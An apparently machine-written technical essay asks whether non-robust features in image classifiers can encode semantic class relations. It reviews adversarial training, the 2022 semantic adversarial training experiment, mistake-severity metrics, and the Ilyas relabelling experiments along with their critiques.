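# Whether Non-Robust Features Can Carry Human Class Relations, and What That Would Require

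## Non-robust features and three meanings of "semantically meaningful"

A non-robust feature is a pattern in an input, usually an image, that helps a machine-learning model predict the right class on ordinary inputs. However, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse the pattern. In photographs, such patterns are mostly too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formally defined these features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and argued that they are common in standard image collections.

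Three years later, *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2022) left to future work the question of whether non-robust features could tell a model how classes relate in meaning when their appearance suggests otherwise. For example, a whale looks like a shark but is more closely related to a cow, since both are mammals. If faint patterns can make a model treat whales as similar to cows, they can presumably also make it associate classes that are connected only by prejudice or accident. Abreu and colleagues warned against embedding biased relationships in a model.

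No one seems to have tested this question directly. There is a good deal of indirect evidence, but researchers have used the same few terms for rather different findings, so we first need to distinguish what those terms mean.

### Classifiers, perturbations and adversarial training

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower a loss, which is large when the true class y gets a low score. A model trained only on ordinary images is called a standard model.

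A perturbation δ is a list of small changes, one per pixel, that is added to an image x to give x + δ. Its size must stay within a budget, ε. One common convention limits the change to each pixel to ε, and another limits the square root of the summed squared changes to ε. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) allowed changes of 0.005 per pixel on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Digital images usually have 256 levels of brightness, so 0.005 is little more than one level.

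Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to construct perturbations within such a budget using little computation. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then moved every pixel by the full ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

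Adversarial training builds this attack into the training itself. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes it as two steps, an inner maximisation and an outer minimisation. The inner step searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image, whose label stays the same. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and L for the loss:

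min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over the data. The most common method for the inner step is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It changes the image in several small steps that increase the model's loss, and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Training on the resulting images produces a robust model. Adversarial training with the earlier one-step version also worked to a degree, cutting the error on perturbed digits in the MNIST experiment from 89.4% to 17.9%.

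### Useful features, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an image into a single number. How furry the image looks would be one. They rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance 1, and for simplicity they take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

The product y·f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so the condition means that the two go together on average. A feature is robustly useful if

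E[inf over δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where "inf over δ" stands for the lowest value that any perturbation within the budget can produce on that image. A robust feature meets both conditions. A non-robust feature meets only the condition for usefulness.

A simplified version of an example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how a feature can be very useful and still fail under attack. Each of 1,000 pixels equals 0.1 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in each pixel is ten times larger than the signal, so the pixel's sign matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging the 1,000 pixels leaves the signal at 0.1 but shrinks the noise to 1/√1,000, about 0.03, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

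Shifting every pixel by 0.2 against the label changes the signal from +0.1 to −0.1 times the label. The average then predicts the wrong label almost as reliably as it predicted the right one before. Shifts of the same size in random directions have almost no effect because they cancel.

| | One pixel | Average of 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary inputs | 54% | 99.9% |
| Right after random shifts of ±0.2 | 54% | 99.9% |
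| Right after a shift of 0.2 against the label | 46% | 0.1% |
| E[y·f(x)] | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| The same under the worst shift within ε = 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.95 |

Goodfellow and colleagues call this adding-up of tiny amounts "accidental steganography", after the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material. For features that are weighted sums of pixels, Goh (2019) shows in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times the feature's sensitivity to change. The average in the toy case has a usefulness of 0.95 and a sensitivity of about 9.5, so it stops being robustly useful once ε reaches 0.1.

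Tsipras and colleagues add one more pixel to their version, which equals the label (+1 or −1) in 95% of images and its opposite in the rest. A shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign, so the pixel is a robust feature, and a model that relies on it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. The faint pixels allow higher accuracy on ordinary inputs, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on those inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not. Adversarial training pushes the model towards the single strong pixel.

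The toy case is a limited picture of real networks because it is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that trained networks are unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that mislead them. The example still explains how a thousand negligible amounts can add up to a decisive one, which is its only purpose here.

Goh found a flaw in the definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose a robust, useful feature is mixed with a useless pattern that tiny perturbations can change greatly. The mixture still correlates with the label because of its robust part, but a small perturbation can reverse that correlation by changing the useless part. The mixture therefore counts as a non-robust feature, even though everything predictive in it is visible to humans. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point about the definition but reply that their experiments rule out such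 mixtures as the explanation of their results. The flaw also matters for class relations, because a relation carried by the visible part of such a mixture would be wrongly classed as hidden under this definition.

A feature is non-robust only relative to a particular perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see a change that large, though they can still read the digits. It makes sense to call a non-robust feature a hidden signal only when the budget is too small for people to notice the change.

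### What a hidden signal might carry

A hidden signal that a model picks up could be "semantically meaningful" in three senses. It might carry class identity, meaning which class the image belongs to. It might carry class relations, meaning how near two classes are to each other beyond the fact that they differ. Or it might carry content that people recognise, such as an edge, a wheel or an ear, once someone amplifies the signal enough to see it. A signal can be meaningful in one of these senses without being meaningful in the others.

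The toy case can be extended to show this. Suppose whales, cows and sharks each have a separate block of 1,000 faint pixels, and every pixel in a class's block is 0.1 brighter in images of that class. A model can use the blocks to identify the class, but they contain no information about relations between classes, because the average images of any two classes are equally far apart, at a distance of about 4.5. Now suppose there is also a fourth block, which is 0.1 brighter in whales and cows and 0.1 darker in sharks. The distance from whale to cow stays at 4.5, but the distance from whale to shark grows to 7.7. The hidden signal now carries a class relation that contradicts the one suggested by the animals' outlines, even though a person looking at any of the four blocks would see noise.

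Abreu and colleagues asked about class relations, which the fourth block handles, but much of the evidence people bring to their question concerns something else. Ilyas and colleagues call features "meaningful" if they are predictive for a standard model, however incomprehensible they look. In this sense, the word refers to class identity. In the same paper, they write that the gradients of robust models look more "semantically meaningful", which refers to recognisable content. A gradient here is a map of which pixels affect the loss most. The remark goes back to Tsipras and colleagues, who found that these maps follow edges and other visible structure in robust models and look like noise in standard ones. Abreu and colleagues use "semantic alignment" to mean how close a model's wrong answers are to the right ones, which is about class relations.

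Conflating these meanings invites two unsound inferences. The first is from identity to relations: because hidden signals suffice to train a working classifier, as Ilyas and colleagues discovered, they must contain something of what the classes mean. But the three separate blocks would also train a working classifier, and they carry no information about mammals. The second is from a lack of recognisable content to a lack of relations. Abreu and colleagues call it intuitive to assume that signals people cannot see should have less to do with meaning, but report that their own experiment suggested the opposite.

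### Nearness in meaning and nearness in looks

Things that are close in meaning usually look alike, as oaks and maples do, or buses and trucks. Abreu and colleagues give an exception in which someone sends a household robot to fetch cough syrup and it brings back the wrong item. Prescription drugs are closer to cough syrup in meaning, but a bottle of apple juice looks more like it.

ConceptNet, an online network of concepts, supports this. Its entry *en prescription drug (n, artifact)* places prescription drugs under medicine, while *en apple juice* groups apple juice with fruit juice and beverages. Yet Abreu and colleagues use the example to show that the owner may trust a robot that brings the drugs less than one that brings the juice. A mistake can be closer in meaning to the correct answer and still be the worse one to make, so a model can learn class relations without learning which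 errors do harm.

Researchers usually measure nearness in meaning with WordNet, a database of English in which nouns form a tree of "is a kind of" links. Path similarity converts the number of links p on the shortest path between two concepts into a score between 0 and 1. The documentation of Wn, a software library for such databases, gives the formula as 1/(p + 1). A concept compared with itself scores 1. "Spatula" and "utensil" are four links apart and score 0.2, while "spatula" and "pancake" are sixteen links apart and score 0.059. The score falls quickly over the first few links and then levels off. Going from one link to two lowers it by 0.17, but going from fifteen to sixteen lowers it by only 0.004. An average of such scores therefore mostly reflects how many pairs are closely related, and barely distinguishes distant pairs from very distant ones.

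CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that much of the relevant work uses, comes with a coarser measure. Krizhevsky's page for the collection sorts the classes into 20 groups of five. Whales are in "aquatic mammals" with beavers, dolphins, otters and seals, while sharks are in "fish". The measure distinguishes only between answers inside and outside the right group. "Cow" is therefore as wrong for a whale as "shark", since neither is in the aquatic mammals group, and the measure would miss the relation in the opening example.

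Both measures are used to calculate mistake severity, the average distance in meaning between a model's wrong predictions and the true classes. Severity matters in practice because, as *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) points out, a self-driving car that takes a lamppost for a tree has a smaller problem than one that takes a person for a tree. Abreu and colleagues compute the average path similarity between wrong predictions and true labels, so a higher number means milder mistakes. They also compute the share of mistakes that land in the right CIFAR-100 group, and found that the two figures rose and fell almost together. Bertinetto and colleagues instead use the height, in the class tree, of the lowest category that contains both the predicted and the true class. A higher number then means worse mistakes, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

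The average covers only mistakes, so it can improve when a model simply makes more mild ones. If a model makes 100 mistakes, half of them in the right group, and then makes another 100, all in the right group, the share in the right group rises from 50% to 75%, but the 50 serious mistakes remain. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that some methods of training on a class tree lowered their average severity largely by adding mild mistakes. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) concludes that the measure alone "does not give a complete picture". Reports of the average therefore also need to give the number of mistakes at each distance.

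A harder problem is that a model can score well without any grasp of meaning. Bertinetto and colleagues note that WordNet and biological taxonomy reflect visual similarity, even though neither classifies things by appearance. A model that relies only on appearance will therefore confuse oaks with maples and get credit for it. Only pairs whose appearance conflicts with their place in the hierarchy, such as the whale and the shark, can reveal a relation that isn't already visible in the image.

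## The training experiment that raised the question

Abreu and colleagues wanted a household robot whose errors its owner would forgive, such as putting a place mat in the dishwasher rather than a phone. Such a robot will often see poorly, so they looked for a training method that keeps mistakes mild when images degrade. They did not set out to study hidden signals. They presented the work at a workshop on trustworthy embodied AI at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper is short and omits several figures needed to judge the result.

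Abreu and colleagues used adversarial training in a new way. Their attack pushed an image towards a wrong answer that was close in meaning to the right one, whereas the usual attack pushes it towards any wrong answer. They hoped that training on such images would draw related classes together inside the model.

### The six models

For each class in CIFAR-100, they listed the five other classes with the highest WordNet path similarity. Whenever an image x of class y came up in training, they picked a target class t at random from the list and searched for the perturbation that most inclined the model to answer t:

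δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that gives the lowest L(f(x + δ), t)

They then adjusted the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In the basic version, that image kept its true label:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x + δ*), y) ]

The search used ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of length ε/4, where ε is the limit on the square root of the summed squared changes. The experiment started with ε = 1 and increased it to 2.5 because the attack often failed to reach the target class early in training.

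All six models were ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer design. They differed in perturbations, labels and number of epochs (passes through the training images).

| Model | Perturbations in training | Label on perturbed images | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | None needed | 200 |
| Robust | Towards any wrong class, ε = 1 | True class | 200 |
| Weak semantic | Towards a related class, ε = 1 | True class | 200 |
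| Strong semantic | Towards a related class, ε = 2.5 | True class | 200 |
| Split-label | Towards a related class, ε = 2.5 | Half true class, half target | 300 |
| Staged | As in the split-label model for 200 epochs, then none for 100 | Half and half, then true class | 300 |

Abreu and colleagues built the staged model last, because their earlier attempts had given disappointing results. They suspected that the standard model got its good results from non-robust features, so they added 100 epochs of standard training to let their own model use them too.

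### Milder mistakes on badly damaged images

On clean images, the standard model made the mildest mistakes of the six. The robust model's mistakes were considerably worse, even when Abreu and colleagues attacked both models with large perturbations. Neither semantic model with true labels improved on the standard model. The split-label model made slightly milder mistakes than those two, but they were still worse than the standard model's. The staged model closed some of the gap with the standard model on clean images, and it made the mildest mistakes of all six under attacks with ε between 1.5 and 2.0.

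Abreu and colleagues also tested three of the models on CIFAR-100-C, a version of the collection with 19 types of ordinary damage, such as blur or a change in contrast, at five levels each. They counted the types on which each model had the largest share of its mistakes in the right group:

| | Standard | Robust | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest damage | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Heaviest damage | 4 | 6 | 9 |

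At the heaviest level, the staged model did better than the standard one on 15 of the 19 types. Averaged over all types, it did best at every level except the lightest.

If the two models were equally good and chance decided the result for each type of damage, one of them would do better on 15 or more of the 19 types only about 2% of the time. However, all 19 comparisons use the same two trained networks and the same photographs, and several of the types are variants of noise or blur. Abreu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The result is therefore decent evidence that these two networks differ, but much weaker evidence that the two training methods differ in their effects. The 11 to 8 split under light damage is close to what chance would produce.

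### Two explanations and their shared premise

The robust model's poor performance surprised Abreu and colleagues, who offer two explanations. One is that staged training aligns non-robust features with class relations. The first stage would link related classes, the second would let non-robust features contribute to those links, and the model could then use those features when the robust ones have degraded. The other is that non-robust features in ordinary photographs already follow class relations more closely than people had assumed.

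If the first explanation is right, someone can teach a model class relations through hidden signals, which Abreu and colleagues proposed to explore further. If the second is right, standard models are already learning them. Both explanations assume that the models made different mistakes because their access to non-robust features differed. The experiment does not establish this, because the models also differed in other ways.

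A fallback on hidden signals also fits poorly with half of the evidence. An attacker with a budget of 2.0 can by definition reverse any feature that is non-robust at that budget, so a model under such an attack has no intact hidden signals to fall back on. The attack pushes each image towards whichever wrong class raises the loss most easily. Mild mistakes under attack then mean that related classes are easy to reach from one another, whichever features are responsible. Ordinary damage such as blur or noise isn't aimed at a particular feature. In the toy case of 1,000 faint pixels, random shifts left the average intact, while a shift against the label reversed it. The results on ordinary damage are therefore the better evidence for a fallback.

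### The labels as another route

In the first stage of training the staged model, each image's label assigned 0.5 to the true class and 0.5 to a related one. The model can learn which classes are related from these labels alone, with or without a perturbation.

If the perturbations had no effect, the model would see ordinary whales labelled half "whale" and half one of its five relatives, with the relative changing at random from one pass to the next. It would minimise its average loss by predicting 50% for "whale" and 10% for each relative. The model would therefore learn WordNet's list of relatives from the labels, just as it would from a soft label written for that purpose. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023) reports milder mistakes from models trained on CIFAR-100 with labels of this general kind and no adversarial perturbations.

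Results from the two semantic models with true labels also suggest that the labels were the problem. Abreu and colleagues attribute the weak semantic model's failure to attacks that seldom reached their target, but the labels may be a simpler explanation. When an attack makes a whale look more like a dolphin to the model but the label is still "whale", the model learns to answer "whale" despite the signs of a dolphin. Over many images, this should push related classes apart, whereas the method was meant to bring them closer together. Splitting the label removes this conflict, and the split-label model was the first to show some improvement. However, it also trained for 100 more epochs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

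The labels can't be the whole explanation, because the split-label model still made worse mistakes than the standard one, so something in the last 100 epochs mattered. Those epochs let the model use non-robust features, as Abreu and colleagues emphasise, but they also brought back unperturbed images and single-class labels. Any of these changes could have helped. To separate them, a model could be trained on the same split labels with unperturbed images for 200 epochs, followed by the same 100 epochs of standard training, but Abreu and colleagues report no such model. The staged model also trained for 300 epochs, 50% more than the standard model it outperformed, and they report no standard model trained for that long.

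### Perturbations large enough to see

A relation that enters through perturbations is hidden only if people cannot see the perturbations. CIFAR-100 images have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2.5 allows every value to change by about 0.045, which is 11 or 12 of the usual 256 brightness levels. The attack could instead use the same budget to change just eight whole pixels by half the range from black to white.

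In an example from Abreu and colleagues, a perturbation in the range of 1.5 to 2.0 makes a visible wheel appear on a ship, and the model classifies the image as an automobile. They call this classification understandable. Ships and automobiles are classes in CIFAR-10, a sister collection, so the example illustrates the size of the perturbation but isn't from the main experiment. The staged model was trained with a larger perturbation budget than this.

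Such images probably became more common as training went on. An attack moves the image along the gradient, and Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradient follows visible structure in robust models. An attack on a model that has already trained on many perturbed images is therefore likely to add recognisable parts of the target class.

In that case, the first stage was like teaching the model that a ship with a wheel added is half ship and half car. This could bring related classes together, but through robust features that a person could point to. The weak semantic model, with ε = 1, came closer to testing non-robust features. It showed no improvement, but because it used true labels, it was hardly a fair test of the idea.

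### Averages that improve when a model gets worse

Abreu and colleagues argue in their introduction for judging models on both their accuracy and the size of their errors. They then report only the second, as an average over mistakes, and give no accuracy for any of the six models. Without accuracies, a better average may reflect nothing more than extra mild mistakes. In this invented case with 1,000 test images, an average over all images exposes the problem:

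| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 700 |
| Mistakes at distance 1 (mild) | 100 | 200 |
| Mistakes at distance 4 (severe) | 100 | 100 |
| Average distance over mistakes | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average distance over all images | 0.5 | 0.6 |

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* gives the general rule that extra mistakes lower the average severity of mistakes whenever they are milder than the existing average.

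This happens with real models too. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, list results for iNaturalist-19, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. A model with standard training gets 70.9% of the images right, and its mistakes have an average distance of 2.23. A model with strongly softened labels gets 22.7% right and has a better average, 2.06. On CIFAR-100 the same two kinds of training give accuracies of 77.8% and 67.9% and averages of 2.33 and 2.21. (Sani and Anand took the soft-label figures from *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, so the models in each pair come from different experiments.)

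Averaging over all images, with right answers counted as zero, corrects this. The soft-label models then do clearly worse, at 1.60 against 0.65 on iNaturalist-19 and 0.71 against 0.52 on CIFAR-100. On this measure, *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation* found that standard training came close to the best of the methods it compared. But as Sani and Anand point out, the measure favours accurate models. Over 1,000 images, a hundred mistakes at distance 5 and five hundred at distance 1 both give 0.5. Papers usually deal with this by reporting several measures. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), for example, gives accuracy, the average over mistakes, the average over all images, and the number of mistakes at each distance.

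The staged model's advantage on heavily damaged images could therefore mean that the model replaced severe mistakes with mild ones, which is what a robot's owner would want. It could also mean that the model made about as many severe mistakes as the standard model and many more mild ones. The second is a real possibility, because the first stage used softened labels of the kind that reduced accuracy in the experiments above. The last 100 epochs presumably recovered some of that accuracy, but no one can tell how much without the figures.

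### An independent check on the robust model

The finding that robust models make worse mistakes is on firmer ground. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, trained standard and robust versions of three networks on 16 CIFAR-100 classes from four groups. They published how often each model got the exact class right and how often it got the group right. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of mistakes inside and outside the right group, per 100 clean images:

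| Network | Training | Inside the right group | Outside it | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 20.3 | 9.1 | 69% |
| | Robust | 19.2 | 12.1 | 61% |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 18.8 | 7.7 | 71% |
| | Robust | 17.3 | 9.8 | 64% |
| AlexNet | Standard | 20.1 | 14.5 | 58% |
| | Robust | 20.3 | 15.3 | 57% |

In the two stronger networks, the robust versions made fewer mild mistakes, but their number of severe mistakes was about 30% higher, so this can't be an effect of averaging. AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the three, showed hardly any difference.

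Bai and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their own work. They found that classes from the same group lie closer together in a robust model's internal representations than in a standard model's, and conclude that robust models capture the class hierarchy better. On CIFAR-10, attacks often changed the robust model's prediction from one animal to another but almost never from a vehicle to an animal. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same pattern of confusions in robust models on several datasets.

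The two sets of findings are compatible. A class's representation is an average over many images, so it can be close to those of related classes even when the images the model misclassifies are not. The second paper also compares pairs of classes within robust models, which doesn't show whether a standard model would do better or worse. Still, the choice of measure matters a lot, because a robust model can look more faithful to the hierarchy in its representations and less faithful in its errors on clean images.

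It is harder to say why robust models make more severe mistakes. If non-robust features carry class relations, that would explain it, because a robust model uses those features less. But adversarial training also penalises the wrong answers that an attack can reach most easily, and these are often related classes. Training a model to separate related classes may leave less of its capacity for telling distant classes apart. Bai and colleagues' figures fit both explanations.

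### A follow-up with visible hybrids

The five nearest classes in WordNet also mostly look alike, so the 2022 experiment provides little evidence about cases such as the whale and the shark. Abreu and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that the methods of Bertinetto and colleagues had done much worse on arbitrary class trees, and left open whether their own would too.

A year later, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2023), in *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks*, deliberately assigned classes to groups that conflicted with their appearance. They took 25 CIFAR-100 classes from five groups that look quite different: flowers, furniture, insects, carnivores and vehicles. They formed five new groups with one class from each, so that a butterfly belonged with a couch, a lion, a rose and a motorcycle. They used an image generator to blend each training picture with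 the other classes in its new group, and used the blends in training with labels split evenly between the two classes.

On clean images, the models with blends had no larger a share of their mistakes in the assigned group than a standard model did. Under attack, their share was considerably larger, and they confused classes that look alike less often. This time Abreu and colleagues also plotted accuracy. The models with blends were more accurate than the standard model at every level of attack, and across all images they more often gave an answer in the right assigned group. Extra mild mistakes therefore cannot explain the improvement, so this result is better documented than the one from 2022.

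However, the follow-up used visible signals. Anyone can see the couch in an image that blends a butterfly with a couch. The follow-up also used split labels again, without a comparison model trained on those labels but no blends. It makes it plausible that training can impose class relations that contradict appearance, but it does not show whether a faint pattern could impose them too.

No one seems to have repeated the 2022 experiment since. The closest recent work is *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), which also combines perturbations with WordNet distances. It uses the distances to score how threatening a perturbation is, so that a change towards a distant class can count for more than a change towards a closely related one. It evaluates perturbations rather than training a model, and it doesn't settle what the staged model had learned or from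 which signal.

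## Relabelling experiments: what a model learns from hidden signals alone

The staged model of 2022 learned from hidden signals, visible changes and softened labels together, so we can't tell from its mistakes which of these mattered. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues isolated the hidden signals by building a training set in which the images appear to have the wrong labels, and only a perturbation too small to notice connects each image to its label. A new model trained on this set could still classify ordinary photographs.

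The relabelling experiment is the best evidence that hidden signals carry class identity. Critics have since found conditions under which the experiment fails, and those conditions also matter for class relations.

### A picture of a bird with the label "cat"

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard model on ordinary images. For each training image, they then chose a target class t and searched for the small change that pushed the model most strongly towards predicting t, much as Abreu and colleagues later did. They replaced the true label of the perturbed image x′ with t. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on these relabelled images and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels.

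In the 2022 experiment, perturbed images kept at least half of the true label, whereas here the target class replaces it entirely. Ilyas and colleagues also used a smaller perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 they set it to 0.5, a fifth of what the staged model's training allowed. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each value by a little over two brightness levels, so a picture of a bird labelled "cat" still looks like an ordinary picture of a bird. If a model learns to recognise cats from such pictures, the information must come from the perturbation.

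The experiments used two methods to choose the targets. Under random relabelling, each image gets a target drawn at random from all the classes. An image labelled "cat" is as likely to show a truck as a frog, so its visible content doesn't help predict the label. Under fixed relabelling, each image gets the class after its own on the list, and images in the last class get the first. All the birds are labelled "cat" and all the deer "dog". Visible content predicts these training labels very well, but a model that relies on it will label birds as cats in ordinary photographs.

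Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which combines some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and fish. The new models got these shares of untouched test images right:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |
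| Guessing evenly among the classes | 10% | 11% |

Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the second collection, so a model that always answered "dog" would probably be right more than half the time. But training on either relabelled set doesn't encourage this, because random relabelling makes all nine labels about equally common and fixed relabelling gives the dogs another group's label.

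The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, where the two kinds of relabelling gave accuracies of 55% and 44%. The new model did not need to share the first model's design. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make a set with fixed labels, then trained five different designs on it. The designs that learned the most from this set were also the ones whose ordinary models were most easily misled by perturbations aimed at the ResNet-50. The simplest explanation is that these networks pick up similar hidden signals from the same photographs.

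### Why the fixed labels are the harder test

Random relabelling has a loophole, which Ilyas and colleagues illustrate with a single visible feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If a perturbation can move the feature by only 0.1, it cannot reverse the sign, so the feature is robust.

With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs. The perturbation raises the feature by 0.1 in all of them, to 1.1 in the cats and −0.9 in the dogs, for an average of +0.1. Images labelled "dog" average −0.1 by the same reasoning. A faint trace of a visible feature now points to the correct class, and a model can learn from it. With fixed labels, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the same perturbation cannot hide this:

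| Average value of the visible feature | Random relabelling | Fixed relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled "cat" | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Images labelled "dog" | −0.1 | +0.9 |

A model that learns from the visible feature in the right-hand column will label every cat a dog. A model can do well on ordinary images only by relying on something else.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much the loophole matters. He took ten features from a simple robust model of CIFAR-10, confirmed mathematically that small perturbations could not reverse them, and trained a linear classifier on those features alone. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. With fixed labels, it reached 6.81%, below chance, as expected from the example.

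Goh calls his 23.5% a weak lower bound because a deeper robust network might extract more than ten linear features do. He compares it with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for random relabelling on CIFAR-10, so visible features may explain more of the result than his comparison implies. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the concern about visible features and replied that it was one of their main reasons for including the fixed labels. The 43.7% from the fixed labels is therefore the better figure to cite for hidden signals alone.

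Fixed relabelling also rules out the mixed features that Goh described. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part of such a mixture. The visible part would still indicate the original class, but the image would now have the wrong label, so the new model should do badly on ordinary images.

A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure but computed the perturbations with a robust model, whose answers seldom change when an image is slightly altered. In the fixed-label version, each training image was labelled with the class that follows its visible class on the list. The new model trained on these labels got only 5.8% of the ordinary images right and answered with the next class for 65.5%, because it had no hidden signal to learn from and learned the visible content instead.

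### Perturbations with nothing to teach

Goh's comments appeared in August 2019 as part of a debate about the paper in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credit the commenters' experiments with refining their understanding of the phenomenon. One of those experiments showed that a perturbation can mislead a model without containing any useful signal.

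Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that mislead one network and no other. Alongside the network under attack, f, he trained ten more from different random starting points. He then searched for the perturbed image x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + the average over the ten other networks of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The left-hand term pushes f towards the target class t, while the average keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class y. If ordinary photographs contain a faint signal for "cat", all eleven networks have probably learned it, and adding it to an image would push all of them towards "cat". The search therefore avoids such signals and exploits quirks of f instead.

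With a perturbation budget of 2.5, the usual attack misled f in 99.9% of cases, and a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer on the same images in 82.5%. Nakkiran's perturbations worked as intended, misleading f in 99.3% of cases but succeeding against a new network in only 1.7%.

He then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of perturbation. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. "True class" is the share of ordinary test images that the new model classified correctly, and "next class" is the share it gave the label that images of their class had in training.

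| Perturbations in the training set | Budget | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack (Ilyas and colleagues) | 0.5 in total | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Usual attack (Nakkiran) | 2.5 in total | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Usual attack (Nakkiran) | 8/255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| One-network attack (Nakkiran) | 2.5 in total | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| One-network attack (Nakkiran) | 8/255 per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

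In Nakkiran's experiment, models trained on perturbations that fooled only one network learned nothing useful about the true classes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many perturbations contain useful signals, not that all do. They added that the result strengthens the link they had proposed between transfer and useful signals, since the perturbations that didn't transfer between networks were also the ones models couldn't learn the classes from. That seems right, and it makes his experiment one of the better arguments for their position.

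Another part of their reply is less secure. They pointed out that their model learned the hidden signal better than the visible content (43.7% against 16.2%), even though both predicted its training labels. But under Nakkiran's limit of 8/255 per value, the usual attack produced the opposite preference. A model can learn hidden signals even when visible ones also predict the labels, but which it learns better depends on how the perturbations are made.

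Nakkiran also showed that a network can be easy to mislead even when its data contain no hidden signal. He used images that were entirely black or entirely white apart from a little noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule for telling black from white withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01. Being easy to mislead is therefore not enough to show that a model uses hidden signals, even if the model was trained on photographs.

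In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell the two kinds of perturbation apart. They train four copies of the attacked network from different starting points and average the copies' outputs for the original image and for the perturbed one. They then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A result near 1 means the perturbation changed the average output about as much as replacing, say, a bird with a cat would. A result near 0 means the average output hardly changed, so the attack exploited a flaw in one network. Crawford and colleagues call such perturbations "adversarial bugs".

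Ordinary adversarial images kept their target class 95.1% of the time after the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Images built with Nakkiran's method went back to their original class 85.7% of the time after the same changes, so their effect depended on an exact arrangement of pixel values.

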